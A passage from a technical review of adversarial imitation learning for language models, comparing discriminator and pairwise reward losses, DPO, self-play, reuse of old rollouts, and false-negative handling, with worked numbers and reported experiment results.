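r = ½ · D · (1 + tanh ℓ)

This function rises from 0 to 1, with values of 0.001, 0.25 and 0.89 at the D values in the table. On the game used for the search, it brought the policy 20% closer to the expert than −log(1 − D) did and raised the policy's score by 12.5%. It also outperformed the earlier functions on average across other small games and simulated robots, although the logit did better on one robot task.

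Chirra and colleagues attribute the gain partly to the new function's boundedness and partly to how little reward it gives poor actions. Most actions during training had logits between −1 and 0, and those near −2 were close to random. At a logit of −2, −log(1 − D) is still about a fifth of its value at D = 0.5, whereas the new function is less than 1% of its own value at D = 0.5. Boundedness alone cannot explain the result, because D is also bounded and did worse than the new function in a direct comparison. Survival bias probably explains some of the logit's poor results on the games, where episodes vary in length, but not the gain over −log(1 − D), which is always positive, like the new function. All the demonstrations came from trained policies. The new function corresponds to no known divergence, so training on it is not guaranteed to converge to the expert.

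### A reward that changes with the policy

The reward in the previous section converges to the log ratio between the expert and a fixed reference. GAIL's discriminator compares the expert with the current policy, so the reward for the same reply can change as the policy changes. In the three-reply example, D for reply A starts at 0.78. It is 0.67 when the policy sends A 35% of the time, and 0.5 when the policy matches the adviser's rate of 70%. If the policy overshoots to 90%, D falls to 0.44 and the logit becomes negative, although A is still the adviser's most common reply.

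The average reward during training is therefore a poor measure of progress, because it can fall when the discriminator improves and rise when the discriminator falls behind the policy. Once the policy matches the expert perfectly, every reply earns the same reward, so the charity could not use the discriminator for best-of-N selection. A discriminator frozen before then would still rank replies, but by how they compare with those of an earlier version of the policy.

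With a KL penalty and the logit as the reward, training instead settles where the policy is proportional to expert^(1/(1+β)) · reference^(β/(1+β)), which is between the expert and the reference. If β is 0.1 in the example, the policy would send A 66% of the time rather than 70%, and the discriminator would still score A slightly higher.

### Recovering a reusable reward

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a reward on which a new policy could train, even in a changed environment. Their method, known as AIRL, first builds the current policy's probabilities into the discriminator:

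D = exp(f) / ( exp(f) + π(a | s) )

Training the classifier adjusts only f. At the optimum, exp(f) equals the expert's probability of taking action a in state s, so f for reply A is log 0.7, or −0.36, regardless of the policy. The policy still trains on the logit, f − log π, which is zero for every reply once the policy matches the expert, but f still differs between replies.

An f that depends on states and actions can still fail in a new environment. Adding γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to a reward, where s′ is the next state, γ is the discount and Φ is any function of the state, never changes the best policy, because the added terms cancel along the way. This is called shaping. The cancellation assumes that each action still leads where it led during training. If someone moves a wall in a maze, a shaped reward may go on paying for steps along the old route, which the wall now blocks. AIRL therefore splits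 f into a reward and a shaping term:

f(s, s′) = g(s) + γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Fu and colleagues prove that, under several conditions, g then equals the true reward and Φ equals the expert's expected future reward, each up to a constant. The true reward and g must both depend only on the state. Taking a given action in a given state must always lead to the same next state. Any two states must also be linked by a chain in which every two consecutive states can both be reached in one step from some common state. Finally, the expert must act as the maximum-entropy model assumes, and training must reach the optimum.

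In small, randomly generated environments, AIRL recovered the true reward up to a constant when g depended only on the state. In a harder test, it learned a reward from a four-legged robot running forwards. Fu and colleagues then shrank and disabled two of the legs and trained a new policy on that reward. The new policy scored 130 on the true reward, compared with 316 for a policy trained on the true reward and −59 for GAIL's original policy. However, restricting g to states lowers performance when the environment stays the same. On one running task, it reduced the score from 1,840 to 892.

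These guarantees are of little use to the charity. In text, the environment never changes, because each action just adds a token. The charity would want its reward to work on new letters and for better policies, but the theorem does not cover errors in a reward fitted to limited data.

### Keeping the training stable

The formula for D* assumes unlimited data. With a finite file of letters, a large enough discriminator can memorise every reply by the adviser and separate them perfectly from the policy's replies, and its logits then grow without limit. Fu and colleagues found that a discriminator scoring whole trajectories overfitted easily. With 50 demonstrations, a policy trained with it scored 461 on the four-legged robot, compared with 1,239 when the discriminator scored single steps.

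A discriminator that can always tell expert from policy also gives the policy little to learn from. If two rollouts have D values of 0.001 and 0.002, −log(1 − D) gives them almost identical rewards. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which scales the difference up to advantages of the usual size, even if it is noise. Damani and colleagues leave out this division.

Regularisation limits how sharply the discriminator can separate expert data from policy data. A gradient penalty discourages large changes in output for small changes in input, and spectral normalisation limits how much each layer can amplify its input. Orsini and colleagues compared seven regularisers and found that spectral normalisation worked best overall. Dropout and weight decay, which are standard in supervised learning, did nearly as well. The four easiest tasks needed none of them. Without a regulariser inside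 the network, the best learning rate for the discriminator was 100 to 300 times lower than the policy's. Human demonstrations required stronger regularisation and smaller discriminators, which suggests that a person's quirks make demonstrations easier to distinguish from the policy's behaviour.

The ranking does not always hold. On three small games, Chirra and colleagues trained policies on −log(1 − D) with Orsini and colleagues' settings. The policies averaged 0.85 with no regulariser and 0.32 with spectral normalisation, where 1 is the expert's score. When Chirra and colleagues used their own reward function, weight decay did best, at 0.96. A developer therefore has to choose a regulariser that suits both the reward function and the task.

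At the start of training, an untrained discriminator gives arbitrary rewards. Ho and Ermon expected that starting from a cloned policy would greatly speed up learning. Orsini and colleagues found that such a policy usually deteriorated quickly, because the first updates came from randomly initialised networks, and that the final gain was very small. This is a good reason to warm up the discriminator by training it alone before the policy changes.

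Damani and colleagues warm up their language-model discriminator for 20 steps, then update it only when its accuracy on the latest rollouts falls below 80%, so that it does not get too far ahead of the policy. Half of the rollouts it trains on are recent and half come from all earlier stages, which discourages the policy from returning to earlier behavior that the discriminator no longer detects. They report that these measures reduced the instability but did not eliminate it. In one experiment on story writing, the discriminator relied heavily on length, and the length of the policy's stories rose and fell during training.

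## Fitting the reward with pairwise comparisons in which the expert wins

A discriminator scores each reply on its own. The charity can instead give the reward model two replies to the same letter, one from the adviser and one from the policy, and train it to score the adviser's higher. The usual loss for this comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for ranking items from paired comparisons:

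loss = −log σ( r(x, y_E) − r(x, y_P) )

Here y_E is the expert's reply, y_P is a rollout, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts the gap between their scores into a probability. When the scores are equal, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 if the adviser's reply scores 2 points higher and rises to 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. Each training step changes the reward in the direction

σ( r(x, y_P) − r(x, y_E) ) · ( ∇r(x, y_E) − ∇r(x, y_P) )

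This is the expert-minus-policy update multiplied by the probability that the current scores assign to the wrong order. Pairs that the reward already orders correctly by a wide margin therefore have little effect. If each reply sometimes wins and sometimes loses, the scores settle instead of drifting apart.

### The best score is again a density ratio

Suppose a letter has only two possible replies, A and B. The adviser sends them with probabilities p_A and p_B, and the policy with probabilities q_A and q_B. In a random pair, A is the adviser's reply and B the policy's with probability p_A·q_B, and the reverse holds with probability p_B·q_A. Pairs of identical replies have no gap and don't affect the fit. Writing d for r(A) − r(B), the average loss from the other pairs is

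p_A·q_B · log(1 + e^(−d)) + p_B·q_A · log(1 + e^d)

Its slope with respect to d is p_B·q_A·σ(d) − p_A·q_B·σ(−d). Since σ(d)/σ(−d) = e^d, the slope is zero when

e^d = (p_A·q_B) / (p_B·q_A), and therefore d = log(p_A/q_A) − log(p_B/q_B)

The loss determines only this difference, so the best score for each reply is log(p/q) plus a constant that can vary from letter to letter. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) proves this for any finite number of replies, as long as the expert and the policy both give every reply some probability. The proof works because the same set of scores minimises the loss for every pair of replies. In the paper's example, the expert sends A 80% of the time and B 20%, and the policy does the reverse. A then beats B in 64% of pairs and loses to it in 4%, so the gap between their scores is log 16,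 or about 2.77.

A perfectly trained classifier's logit is also log(p/q). With unlimited data and an unrestricted model, the two losses therefore produce the same ranking of replies to a letter. Their scores differ only by the constant, which GRPO removes when it subtracts the group's mean.

The constant does matter when scores for different letters are compared. The charity could not, for example, use a score above 2 as its rule for sending a reply without a human check. It also could not calculate log D or −log(1 − D) from a pairwise score, because both require the true logit. Researchers instead use the score itself as the reward. Like the logit, it leads the policy to reduce KL(policy ‖ expert).

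### How the losses differ in practice

The two losses can behave differently when the reward model is limited. Suppose it can only use a reply's length. The adviser answers a complicated letter in 400 words and the policy answers it in 300. For a simple letter, they write 200 and 100. No length cutoff classifies more than three of these four replies correctly, but the adviser's reply is longer in both pairs. Pairing replies to the same letter removes variation that comes from the letter. This helps if the remaining difference is one of quality, but it also makes a shortcut such as length easier to learn.

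The two losses also have different gradients. Suppose the adviser's reply scores 5 and the rollout scores 3. As a classifier logit, 3 means a 95% chance that the adviser wrote the rollout, so the classifier loss lowers the rollout's score with a weight of 0.95 and hardly changes the adviser's. The pairwise loss raises the adviser's score and lowers the rollout's, each with a weight of only 0.12, because their order is already right. Much of the classifier loss's correction shifts the overall level of the scores for that letter, which GRPO discards.

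However, if the reward is a weighted sum of features, the two losses have the same stopping point. Wiliński and colleagues show that a logistic classifier gains nothing from non-zero weights exactly when the expert's average features match the policy's. The same calculation gives the same condition for the pairwise loss.

Neither loss works well once the policy nearly matches the expert. The score gap in every pair should then be close to zero, but training on each pair still raises the score of the expert's reply and lowers the rollout's, with a weight of about a half. These changes cancel only on average, so with a finite number of pairs, the remaining score differences are largely noise.

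### The label records the source, not the quality

Developers more often use the Bradley–Terry loss with human preference data. A person reads two replies, usually from the same model, and picks the better one, so the label is a fallible judgement of quality. When the expert always wins, no one has to compare the replies, but the label shows only who wrote each one. The adviser's reply wins even if the rollout is just as good or the adviser gets the law wrong.

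A reward can fit source labels perfectly without measuring quality. Suppose replies A and B in the three-reply example are equally good. People comparing them would choose each about half the time, and the fitted scores would be equal. With source labels, A still scores 1.66 points above B. The Bradley–Terry formula only approximates how people choose, but it is exact for source labels because, given that the adviser wrote one reply and the policy wrote the other, the probability that the adviser wrote A is σ applied to A's log density ratio minus B's.

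In an experiment by Wiliński and colleagues, a fitted reward scored GPT-5.1's demonstrations above a smaller model's rollouts about 87% of the time, across adult and child readers together. When both replies came from GPT-5.1, one written with the demonstration instructions and one without, the figure fell to 68%. Much of the original separation may therefore have come from differences in style and quality between the two models, rather than from the behaviour the instructions were meant to produce.

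### Generative adversarial distillation

In distillation, a smaller student model learns from the outputs of a stronger teacher. If the teacher is a commercial product, its owner may provide its text but not its token probabilities. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces generative adversarial distillation (GAD) for this situation, with the student as the policy and the teacher as the expert.

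The discriminator starts as a copy of the student, with an added output layer that maps its hidden state at the last token to a single score. For each prompt, the student writes eight replies, each paired with the same teacher reply, and the discriminator trains on these pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss. Its scores for the student's replies then serve as rewards for GRPO, with a KL weight of 0.001. Before this stage, the student trains for one epoch with SFT, and the discriminator trains for one epoch with the pairwise loss.

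The teacher, GPT-5-Chat, answered about 200,000 prompts from LMSYS-Chat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. GPT-4o evaluated the students by writing its own reference answers and scoring the students' replies against them, with 50 meaning equal quality. On held-out LMSYS prompts, a student with 14 billion parameters scored 50.0 before training, 50.6 after SFT and 52.1 after GAD, compared with 51.7 for the teacher. GAD outperformed SFT for all five students on all four test sets.

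These gains are small, and length may explain some of them. The 14-billion-parameter student's replies averaged 439 tokens after GAD and 319 after SFT. Chi and colleagues also chose which saved version of each model to report partly by its GPT-4o score. But in almost every comparison, human annotators preferred the GAD replies more than half the time and the alternative less than 30% of the time. Ma and colleagues later ran GAD as a baseline for their own variant, which keeps old rollouts in the discriminator's training data. GAD beat SFT by 0.1 to 2.4 points, averaged over four test sets, for both of their students and according to all three judge models.

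To compare the two losses, Chi and colleagues trained a student with three billion parameters using each of them.

| Training | LMSYS | Average of the other three test sets |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 47.5 | 46.2 |
| GAD with cross-entropy (classifier) loss | 47.9 | 46.4 |
| GAD with pairwise loss | 48.9 | 47.9 |

GAD lost most of its advantage over SFT when trained with the classifier loss. Since both losses have the same ideal reward, the difference must come from the training process, which Chi and colleagues say is more stable with pairs. They tried only one student size, though, and differences of 1.0 and 1.5 points could partly reflect chance variation between runs.

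Other choices mattered about as much as the loss. Without the discriminator's warm-up, a 7-billion-parameter student's LMSYS score fell from 50.8 to 49.0, slightly below SFT. Giving the 3-billion-parameter student a larger, 7-billion-parameter discriminator lowered its score from 48.9 to 47.8. With a frozen discriminator, the student soon began writing excessively long replies.

In a small simulation comparing GAD with SFT, the teacher's distribution over ten outputs had several peaks, but the student could represent only one. SFT spread the student's probability across all the outputs, whereas GAD, which reduces KL(policy ‖ expert), concentrated it on a part of the teacher's distribution that the student could match.

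### A critic that reasons and can call a tie

Cai and colleagues replace the numerical score with a written judgement. In their method, Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization (RARO), a critic is given a question, an expert answer and a policy answer. It outputs its reasoning as text, followed by a verdict that one answer is better or that they tie. They use the same language model as both policy and critic, with different prompts, and train it in both roles with GRPO.

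The critic's verdict depends on reasoning that it samples token by token, so the expert-minus-policy gradient can't pass directly through it. For a critic that labels single answers as "expert" or "policy", Cai and colleagues show that this gradient is the same as the reinforcement-learning gradient for a critic that earns 1 for each correct label and 0 otherwise. They then extend the idea to pairs, with the following rewards for their mathematics tasks:

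| Verdict | Critic's reward | Policy's reward |
|---|---|---|
| The expert's answer is better | 1 | 0 |
| Tie | 0.55 | 0.6 |
| The policy's answer is better | 0 | 1 |

A critic that is 70% sure which answer is the expert's earns 0.7 on average by naming it, but one that is less than 55% sure earns more by calling a tie. The policy also earns more from a tie than the 0.5 it would average from a coin flip. Ties make source labels less harmful because a rollout that matches the expert's answer no longer has to lose, and near parity the policy can receive a steady reward instead of a random one. The tie option also lets the critic avoid guessing near parity. Cai and colleagues credit the pairwise design for this, but without ties a pairwise critic would still have to guess between two equally good answers.

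RARO was tested on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24, on the DeepMath set of mathematics problems, and on writing poems. It beat the best alternative that did not use a program to check answers by 13.7 percentage points on Countdown, and by 8.2 points on DeepMath with a 7-billion-parameter model. Reinforcement learning with such a program still did better than RARO, by 3.3 points on Countdown and 8.7 on DeepMath. GPT-5, as judge, preferred the RARO policy's poem to the published original about four times as often as it preferred the SFT model's.

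On Countdown, RARO's gain over SFT depended on having enough tokens to reason. With 512 tokens per answer, both scored about 41%. With 4,096 tokens, RARO reached 61%, while SFT did not improve. The SFT model had learned from demonstrations that contained answers without reasoning. RARO doesn't need demonstrations of reasoning, because its critic compares only the answers and the policy can find any reasoning that produces good ones.

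Cai and colleagues tested the parts of the method by removing them one at a time, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model on DeepMath. Accuracy was 41.3% with the full method. It fell to 39.4% with separate models for policy and critic, 38.6% without the tie option, 36.9% when the critic judged one answer at a time, and 35.9% when it judged without reasoning first. Without reasoning, the critic labeled every pair a tie, so the policy had nothing to learn from. Each figure has a standard deviation of about 1.9 points, so the evidence for reasoning and for pairs is stronger than for the tie option or the shared model.

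The trained critic can also choose among the policy's own answers. Cai and colleagues had the policy write 16 answers to each DeepMath problem, then used the critic to pick the winners in a knockout tournament. This raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 57.8% to 68.4%. The critic had trained only on pairs containing an expert's answer, so on these problems at least, learning to recognise the expert's answers also helped it pick out correct ones. The expert answers to these problems are correct, so the source of an answer is a much better guide to its quality than it would be for letters of advice.

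### Direct preference optimisation and self-play

The charity can also use the pairwise loss without training a separate reward model. Like Li and colleagues' second algorithm, this relies on rearranging the exact solution to express the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β · log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β · log Z(x)

In the Bradley–Terry loss, one reply's reward is subtracted from another's. Both replies answer the same letter, so the terms with Z cancel, leaving

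loss = −log σ( β·log[ π(y_E | x)/π_ref(y_E | x) ] − β·log[ π(y_P | x)/π_ref(y_P | x) ] )

This is direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method designed for human preference data, with the expert's reply as the winner and a rollout as the loser. Minimising the DPO loss trains the policy directly, without reinforcement learning. The reward is implicit and equals β times the log ratio of the policy's probability for a reply to the reference policy's.

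By the density-ratio result, if the rollouts come from the reference policy, the best policy is proportional to π_ref · (p/π_ref)^(1/β), where p is the expert's distribution. When β is 1, this policy matches the expert. When β is smaller, it exaggerates how the expert differs from the reference. In the three-reply example, a policy trained with a β of 0.5 would send A 94% of the time, compared with 70% for the adviser. Continually refitting the discriminator during training avoids this exaggeration.

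Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), which Li and colleagues used for comparison, applies this loss in rounds. After each round, the latest policy becomes the new reference and generates new losing replies, so a later round can correct the overshoot, though it may overcorrect. If every round reached its optimum with β at 0.5, the second round would return the policy to where it started, and with a smaller β the policy would swing further each time. Stopping each round early avoids this.

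Another weakness of SPIN is that its loss depends only on how the probability of the expert's reply changes relative to that of the rollout. The loss can therefore improve while the expert's reply becomes less likely, as long as the rollout's probability falls by a larger factor. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) observed in *How to Leverage Demonstration Data in Alignment for Large Language Model?* that the demonstrations became less probable during SPIN training. The lost probability has to go to other replies, which may appear in neither the demonstrations nor the rollouts.

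One remedy is to drop the pairs. DPO needs them to cancel Z, but if the reward is exactly log(p/π_ref) and β is 1, then Z is the sum of π_ref · p/π_ref over all replies, which is just the sum of the expert's probabilities, or 1. The policy's log ratio can therefore serve as the logit in an ordinary classifier loss, which falls as the policy makes each demonstration more likely than it was under π_ref. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the same demonstrations solved 31.8% of a set of school mathematics problems with this loss, 28.6% with SPIN and 28.1% with SFT. On a programming test, it scored 36.6%, 31.7% and 26.8%, respectively.

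Here the classifier loss beat the pairwise loss, whereas Chi and colleagues found the opposite. The results probably differ because GAD and SPIN use the score differently. In GAD, a separate model produces the score, and GRPO discards its overall level. In SPIN, the score is the policy's own log-probability, so its level determines how often the policy gives the expert's answer. Xiao and colleagues also tuned an extra setting that gives demonstrations more weight, which may account for part of their gain.

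### Tests against DPO

Two groups have compared DPO with adversarial training on the same demonstrations. Wiliński and colleagues compared DPO with PARED, which trains the policy on the eight-feature reward and refits that reward as the policy changes. Cai and colleagues compared RARO with three rounds of DPO and reported the best DPO round for each measure.

| Adversarial method and test | Model | DPO | Adversarial method |
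|---|---|---|---|
| PARED, win rate without SFT | Qwen, 3B | 46.9% | 72.1% |
| PARED, win rate after SFT | Qwen, 3B | 82.0% | 85.8% |
| PARED, win rate without SFT | Gemma, 4B | 47.1% | 51.7% |
| PARED, win rate after SFT | Gemma, 4B | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| RARO, Countdown accuracy | Qwen, 1.5B | 40.4% | 54.4% |
| RARO, DeepMath accuracy | Qwen, 7B | 36.9% | 57.5% |
| RARO, win rate against published poems | Qwen, 7B | 5.1% | 25.0% |

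The PARED win rates are against each original model, so they do not compare the two trained policies directly. After SFT, the 95% confidence intervals for the Qwen models overlap (83.0% to 88.2% for PARED, 78.9% to 84.7% for DPO). Without SFT, the gap is far too large to be chance. There, the judge had no consistent preference between the DPO model and the original in 344 of 800 comparisons, compared with 191 for PARED, so DPO may have hardly changed the model.

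These results don't isolate the effect of the loss. PARED trained for 1,250 steps on fresh rollouts, while DPO trained for 250 steps on a saved set. The losing replies in Gemma's DPO run came from Qwen, so they did not show Gemma's own faults. PARED's classifier also received helpfulness and harmlessness ratings from a much larger model, while DPO had no such ratings. Fresh rollouts or better features could therefore explain PARED's lead.

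In the RARO comparison, DPO received new rollouts before each round, but more rounds often made it worse. On Countdown, accuracy fell from 40.4% after one round to 32.2% after three. On DeepMath, the 7-billion-parameter model ended at 32.8%, below the 44.2% it had scored before any training. Overshooting may have contributed, since β was only 0.1. DPO also started from the SFT model, which had learned to answer without useful reasoning, so much of RARO's advantage on these tasks probably comes from reasoning. The results for poems were less one-sided. With three billion parameters, DPO scored 69.8 out of 100 from the GPT-5 judge after its third round, close to RARO's 71.9.

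### Why implicit rewards generalise worse

DPO's implicit reward can also score replies, for example in best-of-N selection. Several studies had found that implicit rewards rank new replies less accurately than explicit rewards, which come from an added output layer, as in GAD. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* The two types can share the same starting model, data and Bradley–Terry loss, and differ only in how they compute the score.

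One proposed explanation was that an implicit reward is harder to learn, because raising its score for a good reply means making the model more likely to write that reply, and writing a good answer can be harder than recognising one. Razin and colleagues prove that a model doesn't need to be able to write correct answers for its implicit reward to recognise them. The implicit reward can score every correct answer at least δ above every incorrect one while the model's chance of producing a correct answer grows by a factor of no more than e^(δ/β). If δ is 1 and β is 0.5, that factor is about 7, so a chance of one in a billion would rise to at most about 7 in a billion.

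They confirmed this with a puzzle whose solution is a route that visits every point in a network once and returns to the start. Such a route is hard to find but easy to check. The implicit reward distinguished valid routes from invalid ones with 99.3% accuracy on new networks, slightly better than the explicit reward's 98.0%, but the same model could not produce a single valid route.

Their explanation is that implicit rewards depend more on the exact words. An explicit reward is computed from the model's internal representation of the whole reply, which tends to be similar for replies with similar meanings. An implicit reward is the sum of the log ratios of individual tokens, so training it to favour "your landlord must give two months' notice" may not raise the score of "the owner has to tell you eight weeks ahead", and can even lower it.

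Razin and colleagues tested this with six language models of one to eight billion parameters, trained on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. The implicit rewards were usually less accurate than the explicit rewards on new replies from the same dataset and on paraphrased or translated replies. On mathematics and code, which differed from the training data in subject, the implicit rewards were at least as accurate.

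The labels in UltraFeedback compare the quality of replies. If the expert always wins, an implicit reward has many more word-level cues to learn from, because any stock phrase that the expert uses and the policy doesn't will predict the winner.

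## Choosing and mixing the expert data and the rollouts

With either loss, the reward model learns a density ratio between the replies labelled as the expert's and the replies they are compared with, so changing either set changes the reward. Until now the charity has compared the adviser's replies with the current policy's. It could also keep old rollouts, relabel good rollouts as the expert's, or replace the adviser's replies with a model's imitations of them.

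### Keeping old rollouts

Suppose the policy invents statutes early in training, and the reward model learns to penalise this. After an update, the policy starts refusing to answer instead, so the latest rollouts contain refusals but no invented statutes. If the reward model is trained only on those rollouts, its score for invented statutes can drift back up while the policy can still produce them.

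To prevent this, Ma and colleagues keep a pool of earlier comparisons, each made up of a prompt, the expert's reply and an old rollout. They call the old rollouts persistent negatives. The replies on the losing side then come from a mixture:

q = (1 − ρ) · current policy + ρ · earlier policies

The best score is still log(p/q) plus a constant, but q is now this mixture. In their two-reply example, the expert sends A 80% of the time and the current policy sends it 20% of the time, so the gap between the scores was log 16, or 2.77, before mixing. If earlier policies sent A half the time and ρ is 0.5, the mixture sends A 35% of the time and B 65%, and the gap falls to log[(0.8/0.35)/(0.2/0.65)], or 2.01. A still scores higher, but a sudden change in the policy now changes the reward less.

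The pool also introduces a bias. Suppose the policy matches the expert exactly while the pool still holds equal numbers of A and B. Fresh rollouts alone would give a gap of zero. With the pool, A makes up 65% of the mixture, the gap is 0.77, and training keeps pushing the policy towards A.

According to Ma and colleagues, pooling recent rollouts helps if it reduces the variance of the learned reward by more than the squared bias it adds. They assume that a reward fitted to fresh rollouts is right on average, so its mean squared error is just its variance, while the error of the pooled reward is its variance plus its squared bias. Their proposition assumes a large enough reduction in variance and does not prove that training achieves it, but the bias should at least be small, because recent policies resemble the current one.

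In their experiments, ρ was 0.5 and the pool held 4,096 comparisons, enough for the last 16 steps of a 748-step run. Pooled comparisons replaced half of the fresh ones in each batch, so the reward model did no extra training, and GRPO still updated the policy on fresh rollouts only. Compared with GAD, which uses only fresh negatives, the pool raised the average score over four test sets by 1.0 to 2.0 points, depending on the student and the judge. Scores rose in all 24 combinations of student, judge and test set, but these are not independent tests because they share prompts and replies.

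The reward model's accuracy was also steadier with the pool. Before each update, Ma and colleagues measured how often it scored the expert's reply above a fresh rollout. In one run, this accuracy fell below 50% six times with fresh negatives and once with the pool. The two policies were writing different rollouts by then, so the comparison does not isolate the reward model. The two final reward models' rankings of identical replies had a correlation of 0.80, so the pool also changed which replies the reward favoured.

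Kostrikov and colleagues reused old rollouts from a replay buffer, which stores experience from the whole of training, so their discriminator compared the expert with a blend of every policy so far. *Adversarial Imitation Learning via Boosting* (2024) argues that this does not guarantee successful imitation when the blend is far from the current policy. In *Provably Efficient Off-Policy Adversarial Imitation Learning with Convergence Guarantees*, Chen, Giammarino and colleagues (2024) proved that training still converges without importance weights if it reuses samples only from the most recent policies and the number of those policies grows more slowly than the square root of the number of training rounds. Under these conditions, the benefit of having more data outweighs the error from using older data.

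*Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching* (2019) corrects the bias at the end of training another way, by adding replayed samples to both the expert's and the policy's sides of the comparison. Once the policy matches the expert, the two sides are identical however old the samples are, so the reward no longer changes the policy. The method gives replayed samples a weight of only 0.1.

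### Are fresh rollouts needed at all?

*SODA* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) goes much further and takes all its rollouts from the student before any training. It first trains the student briefly on the teacher's replies with SFT, then applies DPO with the teacher's reply as the winner and the untrained student's reply as the loser. It has no discriminator and generates no text during training. With a 7-billion-parameter student, SODA took about 4 hours on eight GPUs, compared with about 40 for GAD.

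SODA matched or beat GAD's published scores in 15 of 16 combinations of student and test set, by 0.9 points on average. Using fresh rollouts lowered SODA's scores. When Chen and colleagues replaced the losing replies with new ones from the student at step 100, the score of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen student fell from 49.2 to 48.5. Replacing them at step 200 gave 47.8. A Llama student of similar size showed the same pattern. They attribute this to the partly trained student's replies no longer being clearly worse than the teacher's, which leaves less contrast in the pairs.

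The student's score did depend on the old rollouts being its own. Using replies from a different model family as the losing examples lowered the Qwen student's score to 48.0, and using deliberately poor replies from GPT-4o-mini lowered it to 47.7. The student would rarely produce the faults in such replies, so it gains little from learning to avoid them.

SODA takes its losing replies from the student before SFT but uses the student after SFT as the DPO reference. By the density-ratio result, with β at 1, the best policy for the loss is then the reference multiplied by the ratio of the expert's probabilities to those of the student before SFT. This counts the progress made in SFT twice. In the three-reply example, if SFT has raised A from 20% to 35%, with B at 29% and C at 36%, the best policy would send A 82% of the time, compared with the adviser's 70%.

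An experiment on personal writing style came out the other way. Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, introduced DITTO, which adapts a model to one author from as few as seven texts. After a short round of SFT, the model repeatedly writes new samples for the same prompts and trains on them with DPO. Each batch contains three kinds of pair:

- 70% put a demonstration above a sample from the current model.
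- 20% put a demonstration above a sample from an earlier checkpoint (a saved version of the model).
- 10% put a sample from a later checkpoint above one from an earlier checkpoint.

GPT-4 judged which of two texts sounded more like the author. Across 20 authors, DITTO won 77% of its comparisons with other methods, and SFT won 65%. In a separate study, 16 people compared emails written in their own style without knowing which method had produced them. DITTO won 69% of its comparisons, and SFT won 56%.

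Shaikh and colleagues then changed one part of DITTO at a time. The full method had a win rate of 70.1%. The win rate fell to 63.6% without the pairs that rank demonstrations above samples from earlier checkpoints, and to 57.3% when the model wrote all its samples at the start.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because in SODA's test the new rollouts replaced the old ones, whereas DITTO and Ma and colleagues' method use both. The results of all three experiments support keeping some old rollouts. They differ on whether adding fresh ones helps, and the experiments are too different in other ways to settle that question. A model trained on seven texts can probably memorise them quickly and develop faults that were absent from its first samples. This is less likely with SODA's large set of chat prompts. SODA also depends on a wide gap between teacher and student. Chen and colleagues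 expect it to become less reliable for students of about 72 billion parameters or more, whose untrained replies may be as good as the teacher's.

### Good rollouts labelled as bad

The source labels mark even good rollouts as failures, and these false negatives become more common as the policy improves. To distinguish them from the expert's replies, the reward model has to rely on details unrelated to the task, and it may score good rollouts as low as bad ones.

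Żołna, Saharia and colleagues (2020), in *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, measured how much false negatives hurt learning in BabyAI, a simulated grid world where an agent follows instructions such as putting the green ball next to the red key. Ordinary GAIL solved none of the four levels they tried. To diagnose the problem, they used the true task reward to remove successful rollouts from the negatives, without showing that reward to the policy. The policy then needed at most a tenth as many samples.

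The charity has no true reward to filter its rollouts with. Żołna and colleagues propose making negatives by pairing a trajectory with the wrong instruction. The charity could do this by attaching the adviser's reply about a deposit to a letter about damp. That reply is almost certainly a bad answer to the letter, but the adviser wrote every word, so the reward model can't use authorship to identify it as a negative. But a reward trained this way mainly learns whether a reply fits its letter, and a relevant reply that gets the law wrong could score well. The policy can also exploit the reward's errors on its own rollouts, because the reward model isn't trained on those rollouts with their real instructions. Żołna and colleagues therefore add a second discriminator, which compares the policy's trajectories with the expert's while the instruction is hidden. With this addition, the agent approached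 a 100% success rate.

### Treating rollouts as unlabelled

Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, keep the rollouts but stop calling them failures. They treat them as an unlabelled mixture of good and bad, in which a share η is good. If the good rollouts are distributed like the expert's demonstrations, then any average over the rollouts is η times the average over the demonstrations plus 1 − η times the average over the bad rollouts. Rearranging this gives the average over the bad rollouts, although nobody has identified them. The classifier's loss becomes

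η·E_expert[ −log D ] + E_rollouts[ −log(1 − D) ] − η·E_expert[ −log(1 − D) ]

The first term penalises low scores for the expert. The other two together estimate the penalty for giving bad rollouts high scores.

For a reply that the expert writes with probability p and the policy with probability q, this loss is lowest at D = η·p/q. In the three-reply example with η at 0.2, that gives 0.70 for A, 0.13 for B and 0.04 for C. An ordinary classifier gives the same order, since both depend only on p/q. With unlimited data, positive-unlabelled learning therefore changes the size of the scores but not the ranking. B still scores below A, though it may be as good, because the method identifies good rollouts only by their resemblance to the demonstrations. The method can improve the ranking only when data is limited, because the new loss rewards the classifier less for memorising irrelevant details.

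η also has an upper limit. In the example it is 0.29, because a larger expert-like share would contain more copies of A than the policy writes. If the charity set η to 0.5, the formula would give D = 1.75 for A, which is not a probability, and the loss could fall without limit as D approached 1. Xu and Denil prevent this by keeping the estimated penalty for bad rollouts from falling much below zero.

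They tested the method on simulated robots, with a reward model that took only camera images as input. When an arm had to lift an object, the policy came close to the expert's performance and beat a heavily regularised version of GAIL. On the harder task of stacking one cube on another, it beat GAIL by a wide margin but did not reach the expert's level. They also tested each discriminator on expert demonstrations held out from its training. GAIL's discriminator rejected more and more of them as training went on, a sign that it had memorised its training demonstrations. The positive-unlabelled discriminator continued to accept all of them.

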